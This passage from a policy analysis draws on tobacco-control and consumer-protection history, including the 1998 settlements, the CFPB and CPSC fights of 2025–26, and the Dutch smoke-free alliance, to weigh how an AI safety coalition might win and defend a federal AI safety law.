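The proposal split the health groups. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, who had taken part in the talks, placed great value on FDA regulation and on penalties for missing targets on youth smoking. The American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association were also willing to work on a deal. The American Lung Association and Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which had grown out of the California campaigns, opposed any protection from lawsuits. They argued that the suits were forcing secret company documents into the open, and that the companies were negotiating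 only because they feared ruin. Two of the most trusted figures in public health, the former surgeon general C. Everett Koop and the former FDA commissioner David Kessler, also wanted much tougher terms.

Senator John McCain turned the idea into a bill stricter than the settlement, and the Commerce Committee approved it by 19 votes to 1. The companies then abandoned it and spent about $40 million on advertising that called it a tax increase. In May the Senate removed the cap on lawsuit payouts, which pleased the opponents of immunity but took away the companies' remaining reason to cooperate. On June 17 supporters got 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 they needed.

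Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a veteran of the movement, told this story in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001). He thought the movement had wasted its best chance of a strong national law. He faulted the negotiators for proceeding without their colleagues' agreement, and their opponents for treating concessions as betrayal. His account is persuasive on how badly the two camps treated each other. It is less certain that unity would have won three more votes, because the companies and most Republican senators opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to quarrels among health groups.

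### What came after 1998

Five months later the states settled on their own. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, 46 states dropped their suits in return for $206 billion over 25 years, limits on marketing such as an end to billboards and cartoon characters, and the closure of the Tobacco Institute. Four other states had already settled for about $40 billion. Together the settlements provided two-thirds of the money in the 1997 proposal, with no FDA regulation and no penalties on companies for youth smoking. But smokers kept the right to sue, individually or in groups.

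The 1998 tobacco settlement did not require the states to spend the companies' payments on reducing smoking. From 2000 to 2005 they put about 3.5 percent of the money into tobacco control and used almost a quarter to cover budget shortfalls, according to the Government Accountability Office. The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in the companies' survival. When an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond in 2003, many state attorneys general asked for a smaller one, because the company might otherwise have missed its payments to them. A trust fund paid for by AI companies could likewise give states or unions a financial interest in those companies' survival.

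The money that went to a dedicated organization did better. The agreement created the American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative, with $250 million over ten years and up to $1.45 billion more for public education. Its advertisements told teenagers how the companies had misled them. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) credited the campaign with about 22 percent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002, or about 1.6 percentage points of the drop from 25.3 to 18 percent. But the largest payments stopped after 2003, because they depended on the companies in the agreement keeping more than 99 percent of the market. The agreement also barred the foundation from lobbying. Anthropic's gift to Public First, restricted to public education, is subject to a milder version of this limit.

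Because the health groups held out, they then went eleven years without a federal regulator for tobacco. The FDA had claimed power over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that power. Philip Morris soon began to call for FDA regulation and negotiated the terms with Myers's group, now called the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Rival companies called the resulting bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the best-selling brand. Some health advocates refused to support anything Philip Morris wanted. The Senate passed the bill 79 to 17, and it became law in June 2009.

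The 2009 law gave the health groups the regulation offered in the 1997 settlement without protecting the industry from lawsuits. The smoking rate had kept falling, from 24.1 percent of adults in 1998 to 20.6 percent in 2009, helped by higher prices and local rules. The number of states that completely banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars rose from zero in 2000 to 25 in 2010. The regulator was also slower to act than its supporters had hoped, and in its first fifteen years it neither limited nicotine nor banned menthol cigarettes. The delay in passing the law therefore probably did less harm than Myers feared in 1997. It still mattered, because smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, and a regulator that cut those deaths by even 1 percent would have saved 4,000 lives annually.

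The law also contained a workable preemption clause. States may not set their own standards for how companies make or label cigarettes, but they keep their powers over taxes, sales and smoking in public places. This division resembles the one between development and use in the Great American AI Act. When cities banned the sale of flavored tobacco, the companies sued, as the June letter's signatories predict will happen with AI. The companies argued that a sales ban was really a product standard. Federal appeals courts sided with New York, Providence and Los Angeles County, largely because the clause expressly protected state and local control of sales. The litigation took about a decade, but the states mostly won.

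### The European smoke-free alliance

European health groups accepted a different sort of partial result, a non-binding recommendation. In November 2009 the Council of the European Union, where national governments vote, recommended that every member country protect its people from second-hand smoke. In *Tobacco Control and Health Advocacy in the European Union*, Weishaar, Collin and Amos (2015) studied the alliance that had campaigned for the recommendation. They identified 175 people involved in the process, contacted 48 and interviewed 35, including 18 from health organizations, five policymakers and four tobacco industry representatives.

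About half of the alliance's members wanted to demand a binding law, while the rest thought a recommendation had a better chance. They agreed that the policy must cover all indoor workplaces and public places without exemptions. They gave up legal force but kept the policy's content, which is roughly the opposite of what the American negotiators accepted in 1997. A recommendation also leaves countries free to go further.

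Weishaar and colleagues found four factors behind the alliance's success:

- Its membership was mixed. Scientists and doctors gave it authority, and its range of health groups led politicians and tobacco industry representatives to see it as "the voice of the health sector".
- Its members agreed on a few messages and on the policy they wanted. An earlier World Health Organization treaty on tobacco had already settled much of the detail.
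- They had worked together for years, trusted each other and shared drafts and information.
- A core of experienced people, especially in Brussels, set the strategy and called on allies when they needed them.

Much of the money came from drug companies that sell products to help people quit smoking. They paid for dinner debates in the European Parliament, which health groups helped to organize, and added their own message about support for quitting. Health groups refused to attend a joint consultation with tobacco companies, and the European Commission held two separate meetings. Advocates said the tobacco industry's long record of deception had helped to unite them. Even a representative of the ventilation industry, which had hoped to sell air filters for smoking rooms, thought politicians liked such alliances because the members had already settled their differences.

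The study describes one success, and over half the interviewees came from the winning side. That success was also a nonbinding text, which is easier to win than a law. The study's most useful lesson for AI may be that a coalition can agree faster when it already has a shared blueprint. The alliance could agree quickly in 2007 because the treaty had given it one, and the American safety coalition had nothing similar before its September letter to the Senate.

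### How far the comparison goes

Tobacco control had advantages that AI safety lacks. Researchers could count the deaths, as in the Irish alcohol campaign, so each year of delay strengthened the health groups' case. A run of years without an AI disaster would weaken the safety coalition's case, even if the danger had grown. Cigarettes also do almost nothing useful, so health groups could treat the industry as an enemy and exclude it. AI companies are harder to exclude because hundreds of millions of people find AI useful, and nobody can test a frontier model without the help of the company that built it.

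The European alliance's ties to drug companies therefore offer only limited support for the coalition's reliance on Anthropic. Drug companies sold no tobacco products and gained when people quit smoking. Anthropic sells the product that the rules would govern, so it resembles Philip Morris in 2009 more than a maker of nicotine patches. Health groups got a useful law out of their deal with Philip Morris, but they had other sources of money and could walk away from the deal.

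AI companies' requests for regulation also have a precedent in tobacco, where Philip Morris made similar requests for years. OpenAI recommended mandatory review of models in June, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. In September OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress for "meaningful action over policy perfection". The trade group Chamber of Progress has called on the new Congress to set safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The rules a company will accept without preemption are a better guide to its position than its requests. By 2009 Philip Morris supported a law that left most state powers intact and gave it no immunity, and the safety coalition could ask AI companies to support a law on the same terms.

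The source of pressure differs too. The cigarette companies negotiated because of lawsuits, and a deal that ended the suits would have ended the pressure. AI companies also face lawsuits, including California's case against OpenAI, but they complain mainly about state legislation. A broad preemption would therefore remove much of their reason to negotiate again. This argument is strong against the June draft but much weaker against the July bill, which left the states free to pass any law that did not deal with transparency, audits or incident reports.

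The hardest question to answer from the tobacco evidence is how long the coalition should hold out for a full safety law. Suppose a full law is worth 80 points of protection a year, a partial deal 50 and today's state laws 30, and that accepting the partial deal would permanently rule out the full law. Over ten years, the partial deal gives 500 points. Holding out gives the same total if the full law arrives after six years, and more if it arrives sooner. With these values, holding out is better only if the wait takes up less than three-fifths of the period that matters.

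Health groups could take a long view because smoking will keep killing people for decades. On these numbers, their eleven-year wait was worthwhile if the benefits are counted over more than about eighteen years. Someone who thinks the next four years will decide whether AI is safe would need the better law in less than two and a half years, which means from the Congress that takes office in January. Even that would be too long to wait if a partial law would be easy to strengthen later. The case for refusing a partial law would be stronger if it permanently blocked state rules, as the 1969 law did for cigarette advertising.

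## What keeps safety laws and agencies alive: evidence from consumer protection

Whether the safety coalition accepts a partial law soon or waits for a full one, it will have to defend what it wins. Advocates disagree about what that takes. Some expect a good law to create its own defenders, so they would pass one first and build strength afterward. Others think a law without an organized movement behind it will weaken under the first hostile president. American consumer protection is a good test of these views. Reformers won many laws in the 1960s and 1970s, lost ground after 1978, and won a powerful new agency in 2010, which the Trump administration has tried to dismantle since 2025.

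### How a law can create its own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, welfare and government purchasing after Congress passed them. Kelman (2008) called such reforms, which are meant to benefit the general public, the hardest kind to achieve because powerful groups rarely support them. Patashnik argued that a reform lasts when it breaks up the old arrangement of agencies and lobbies and gives people a stake in the new one. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and then abolished the agency that had set fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, and few wanted to return to regulation. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed loopholes but left the same committees writing tax law and the same lobbyists asking them for exceptions. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer,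 2013) reports that President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, was soon pushing for new corporate loopholes.

Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, is a classic example of policy feedback. Doctors might have boycotted it when it began, so President Johnson invited American Medical Association leaders to the White House and asked their top official, in front of reporters, whether doctors would cooperate. The official promised that they would obey the law. Johnson was confident because he expected retired people to defend their new benefits and the public to blame any doctor who refused them care. Older Americans soon regarded Medicare as theirs by right, and members of Congress have consistently supported it since.

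A safety law has much less of this protection, because the people it keeps safe from AI-assisted terrorism don't get a monthly check. In a 2021 interview for the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that a policy is likely to run into trouble when its benefits are spread thinly and its losses fall heavily on a few, as they do with a frontier AI law. He also thought opinion polls at the time of passage were a poor guide to whether a law would last, and gave more weight to organized groups. If he is right, 91 percent support for AI guardrails is weak evidence that a law would last after it passed.

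Patashnik cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a new federal program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years, including a 1 percent chance of being ended. Over the decade, that adds up to a 34 to 40 percent chance of being altered or ended, including about a 10 percent chance of being ended. They studied spending programs, so a regulator with rich opponents may do worse.

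He concluded from this that Congress can safely put an early expiry date on a popular benefit, because recipients will demand its renewal, but that a program with scattered beneficiaries should be permanent or last at least a decade. An AI safety law should therefore have no expiry date, even if adding one could win its sponsors a few votes.

The next Congress will offer mixed conditions for passing a durable law. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, cited by Patashnik, found that later Congresses are less likely to repeal a law that had support in both parties. An AI law will need that support to pass the Senate. But Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, cited by Patashnik and Zelizer, found that laws lasted longer in their original form if one party controlled Congress and the White House when they passed. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver 2020) criticizes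 policy analysts for usually asking only whether a proposal can pass.

### The consumer movement's good years

In 1965 the federal government set almost no safety rules for cars. That November Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of ignoring known dangers in their designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him. A Senate subcommittee found out, and the company's president apologized at a hearing in March 1966. By September Congress had passed a law that let the government set safety standards for new cars, without a vote against it in either chamber. Nader was the kind of policy entrepreneur Wilson had in mind. He also sued General Motors for invading his privacy and spent the $425,000 settlement on new campaign groups.

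Congress went on to pass more than two dozen laws on consumer protection, pollution and workplace safety. In 1972, it created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to set standards for thousands of products, after a national commission estimated that household products killed 30,000 Americans a year. Supporters tried to keep industry from controlling the new agency. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Outside groups could offer to draft standards, and anyone could petition for a rule and go to court if the commission refused. This open process was slow. Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, drafted a standard for power mowers in the mid-1970s, but the commission didn't issue the final rule until 1979.

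### The business counter-mobilization

In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), the political scientist David Vogel explained how companies recovered from these defeats. They had lost partly because they were not used to working together in Washington, and they learned to. Chief executives of the largest firms formed the Business Roundtable in 1972, and the number of companies with registered lobbyists rose from 175 in 1971 to nearly 2,500 in 1982. Vogel also thought that voters favored strict rules while they took growth for granted, and became more willing to listen to business after the recession and inflation of the 1970s. Nader's allies had about ten years before the business response reached full strength. The AI safety coalition will not have a similar head start, because AI companies have had lobbyists and super PACs since before the first federal safety law.

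Nader's main goal in the 1970s was a federal agency that would argue for consumers before other agencies and in court, but have no power to regulate. Both chambers passed versions of the bill in 1975, but President Ford threatened a veto. President Carter supported it, and polls mostly showed that the public did too, yet in February 1978 the House rejected it by 227 votes to 189, with more than 100 Democrats voting no. Business groups had recruited local company owners to call their representatives, while the consumer groups had few organized members in most districts. Nader had also attacked wavering Democrats by name, and some of them resented it. The episode supports both Skocpol's complaint about movements without local chapters and Leicht's warning about how campaigners treat legislators who are open to a deal.

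The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) got into trouble the same year, when its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, proposed banning television advertising to children too young to understand it, along with some advertising of sugary food to older children. Broadcasters, toy makers and cereal companies fought the proposal together. Even the *Washington Post*, which had often supported consumer causes, ran an editorial titled "The FTC as National Nanny". The commission was also writing rules for funeral homes, used-car dealers and other trades with members in every congressional district, so it faced opposition from many industries at once. In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse for a day, took away the legal basis for the children's rule, and gave itself a veto over new FTC rules.

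In 1981 the Reagan administration wanted to abolish the CPSC. Congress refused, but cut the agency's budget and told it to rely on industry's voluntary standards where these were good enough. Congress also repealed the section that let people petition for rules and sue over a refusal. The agency had nearly 1,000 employees in 1980 and about 400 in 2007, when a wave of recalls of toys with lead paint persuaded Congress to strengthen it again. Most of the consumer laws stayed in place during those years, and the damage came through budgets, procedures and appointments, much as Wilson had expected.

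Auto safety held up better, partly because it had a rich ally. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts within a few years, but the Reagan administration canceled the order in 1981. State Farm, a large insurer, sued. Insurers pay for crash injuries, so they had a direct interest in safer cars. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the cancellation. The government issued a new rule in 1984, and Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991. State Farm defended a policy it had a stake in, as Patashnik would predict, though the 1966 law had not created that stake.

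### How the consumer groups paid their bills

| Group | Main income | Main weakness | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers Union, now Consumer Reports | Magazine sales | Subscribers paid for product tests, not campaigns | Active |
| Public Interest Research Groups (PIRGs) | Fees on students' college bills | Courts and colleges could stop the fees | Active, with more money from donations |
| Public Citizen | Small donations | Income depended on the news and on Nader's reputation | Active |
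| Groups taking part in FTC rulemaking | Federal payments for their costs | Congress and the president could end them | Payments ended in the early 1980s |

Consumers Union solved the free-rider problem before Olson described it, by selling a magazine that people bought for help choosing products such as washing machines. Part of the money could pay for advocacy, and the organization helped to found the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Auto Safety. But its board had to keep subscribers happy, and Nader left the board in 1975 after pressing it to spend more on campaigning.

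The student Public Interest Research Groups (PIRGs), which began in Oregon and Minnesota around 1970, collected money by default. Students voted to add a few dollars to everybody's bill, and anyone who objected could ask for a refund. A $5 annual fee on a campus of 30,000 students would raise $150,000 before refunds. Few students bothered to ask for their money back, for the same reason that few would have bothered to donate. In 1985 a federal appeals court stopped Rutgers University from collecting such a fee, ruling that it forced students to pay for political views they might reject. The PIRGs came to depend more on paid canvassers who asked for donations door to door.

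Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971 and refused corporate and government money. Mailed appeals raised about $1 million in the first year. Some donors stopped giving after his 2000 presidential campaign, which many Democrats blamed for their defeat, although he had left the organization twenty years earlier.

All three private sources of money lasted and the government source did not. The sample is small, and many of Nader's smaller groups also disappeared, but it suggests that an advocacy group can survive for fifty years on modest private income if no single funder can cut off that income. The safety coalition has no equivalent of *Consumer Reports*. A subscription service that told businesses which AI models had passed independent tests might fill that role, provided that developers paid nothing toward it.

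### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a new consumer agency in the article "Unsafe at Any Rate". She pointed out that regulators kept fire-prone toasters out of shops but let lenders sell mortgages with a one-in-five chance that the family would lose its home. The 2008 financial crisis gave her proposal a chance to become law. More than 200 consumer, labor and civil rights groups formed the coalition Americans for Financial Reform, and in 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as part of the Dodd-Frank Act.

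Supporters of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau knew how Congress had used budgets against the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The law that created the bureau therefore let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, up to 12 percent of the Fed's operating expenses, so Congress would not vote on its budget each year. A single director served a five-year term, and the president could remove the director only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down that job protection in 2020 but upheld the funding in 2024. By then the bureau had returned billions of dollars to consumers, and the total is now over $21 billion (Duncan 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Funded*).

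In February 2025 President Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and Vought told the staff to stop nearly all work. That July, the budget law that ended many clean-energy credits also cut the bureau's funding cap from 12 to 6.5 percent. Vought then refused to ask the Federal Reserve for more money. In July 2026 he told a House panel that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

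Courts repeatedly stopped the Trump administration from closing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The staff union won an injunction against mass layoffs in March 2025, and an appeals court upheld it in June 2026 (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes the June ruling more cautiously, as a decision to let a lower judge examine the newest layoff plan first. In July the bureau and the union agreed to freeze the cuts until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). In September 22 attorneys general won a ruling that the bureau's head must request the money it needs (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*). Two other judges had already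 reached similar conclusions (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau survived, but it did very little. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 1, 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year before. Almost 40 percent of its staff had left by July. The layoff plan would dismiss nearly half of those who remain, leaving roughly 570 people, 67 percent below the bureau's former size. The bureau said it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and stay within its legal authority.

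The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's next leader may be Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was its deputy director during Trump's first term. In September, a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 along party lines to advance his nomination, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026).

### The firings at the Consumer Product Safety Commission

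The older agency lost its independence faster. In May 2025 its three Democratic commissioners voted to keep the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, from entering headquarters to fire staff. Later that day they were sent emails announcing their own dismissals. Public Citizen sued, and a Maryland judge reinstated them, but the Supreme Court let the firings stand while the case continued. In June 2026 the Court ruled in a separate case that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). An appeals court then ruled against the commissioners, and the Maryland judge closed their case on November 30 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, 2026, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*).

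The commission regained its quorum only in September, when the second of two new members took office. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, spoke of "record-setting results" in the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), but the announcement gave no figures.

### Why some legal protections held

The limits on firing the heads of independent agencies depended on a 1935 Supreme Court precedent, and they fell when a majority of the justices rejected it. Congress cannot restore them by ordinary law. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve (Viviani, 2026, *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies*), but a new AI regulator could not count on the same exception. Lawyers expect agencies' priorities to change faster with each president, according to Law360's *Volatility May Follow As Justices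 Make Agency Firings Easier*.

The funding rule did better in court because Congress had written it as a duty with a definite source of money. Its drafters wanted to stop a hostile Congress from defunding the bureau, but in 2025 the threat came from the bureau's own head. Judges could order him to request money, but they could not easily make him use it to investigate a bank, because American courts generally let agencies decide which cases to bring.

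The groups that defended the bureau had lawyers and a legal right to sue. The states had worked with it for years, the union's members would have lost their jobs, and Public Citizen's lawyers also worked on the union's case. They preserved an agency with about 1,000 employees, which a later director could revive more easily than one with no staff. But the $21 billion had not created a constituency like Medicare's. A family that got a refund from its bank in 2016 had little reason to think about the bureau in 2025, and many families may never have known who had arranged the payment.

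### Rebuilding a coalition in the Netherlands

From 1975, a body called STIVORO coordinated the Dutch campaign against smoking, with money from the government and three large health charities. In 2010 a new government cut spending and allowed smoking in small bars again, and STIVORO closed. *Accelerating tobacco control at the national level with the Smoke-free Generation movement* (Willemsen and Been, 2022) describes how the cancer, heart and lung charities rebuilt the campaign without the state.

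An alliance for a smoke-free society formed in the Netherlands in 2014. Its members endorsed a fixed set of aims, and a small central office made the daily decisions. The Dutch dislike being told how to live, so the alliance talked about protecting children. Its first television advertisements, in 2015, showed young children saying they disliked adults' smoking. The alliance had about 40 partner organizations within a year and more than 100 by 2018, including doctors' groups, universities and many towns. Between 2016 and 2021, the share of adults who knew the slogan "Smoke-free Generation" rose from 33 to 73 percent.

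Another group, the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, attacked the tobacco industry's access to officials. It published the names of people connected with the industry, and in 2016 it took the government to court for breaking a treaty that requires countries to protect health policy from tobacco companies. The government gave in and stopped consulting the companies. In 2017 the parties forming a new government adopted the alliance's goal, and a sympathetic minister took charge. More than 70 organizations signed a national agreement in November 2018 that led to higher taxes, plain packaging and smoke-free schools. Adult smoking fell from 21.7 percent in 2019 to 20.2 percent in 2020.

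The campaign recovered because the charities had their own donors, staff and reputations, which the government could not take away. It still took eight years, and luck helped. Willemsen and Been write that the minister was personally committed, and that industry lobbying of parliament limited the tax rise. Progress stopped in 2021, when the country went nine months without a new government, although the pandemic also affected smoking. Both work in tobacco research, and evidence from one country can't show what would have happened without the alliance.

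### Five features to build into an AI law

These cases suggest that independent funding is necessary but protects only an agency's existence. Congress could improve on the CFPB's version by having frontier developers pay a fixed annual fee directly into the regulator's account, without its head having to request the money. A similar arrangement would have kept the CFPB funded when Vought refused to request money, but it would not have made him open a case. A later Congress could also lower the fee, as it lowered the bureau's cap. The coalition's own groups need separate funding, since STIVORO and the groups in FTC rulemaking lost income when governments changed.

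A right to sue worked for State Farm and for the CFPB's staff union. But Congress can repeal the right and leave the agency in place, as it did with the CPSC. Federal courts rarely hear suits from people who fear a future accident, so the law should give the right to those with a present stake, such as states and employees. Insurers would also have a stake if developers had to pay for the accidents their models caused. The regulator's duties also have to be specific. If the law says the regulator "shall" test every model above a certain size within 60 days, a judge can see whether it has done so, but a regulator that "may" test models can legally test none.

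State enforcers have the strongest recent record, since the attorneys general won the ruling on the CFPB's funding. They also enforce the law when a federal agency will not. But the GAO found that the bureau had withdrawn from joint enforcement with the states and stopped taking part in shared examinations, so the states lost help when they most needed it. Few states could test a frontier model alone. If ten states each paid $3 million a year, a shared testing office would have twice the $15 million currently authorized for the federal center that tests models. Federal law would have to leave states free to run such an office.

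Professional auditors come closest to Patashnik's idea of a group invested in a reform. The law that strengthened the CPSC in 2008 required independent laboratories to test children's products. It placed that duty directly on manufacturers, so the duty does not lapse when the commission lacks a quorum. In 2011 Congress eased the rules for small manufacturers but kept the testing requirement. AI audits could work the same way if licences stayed valid when the federal office stopped issuing them. Auditors would have good reason to defend the requirement to hire them. But auditors chosen by developers may be lenient, as Bullock warned, so the regulator should assign them.

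Support from doctors, towns and sports clubs helped the Dutch alliance, since each had its own reasons to take part. But by 2022 the alliance had grown too large to run from one office, and its founders replaced it with a looser network. The CFPB's coalition was also broad, with more than 200 groups, but few of them had influence among Republicans, and senators were still split by party over the bureau in 2026. The AI coalition already has conservative allies who want government approval of powerful models. It would be worth giving them a part in running the law as well as passing it, for example by letting Republican attorneys general help choose the auditors.
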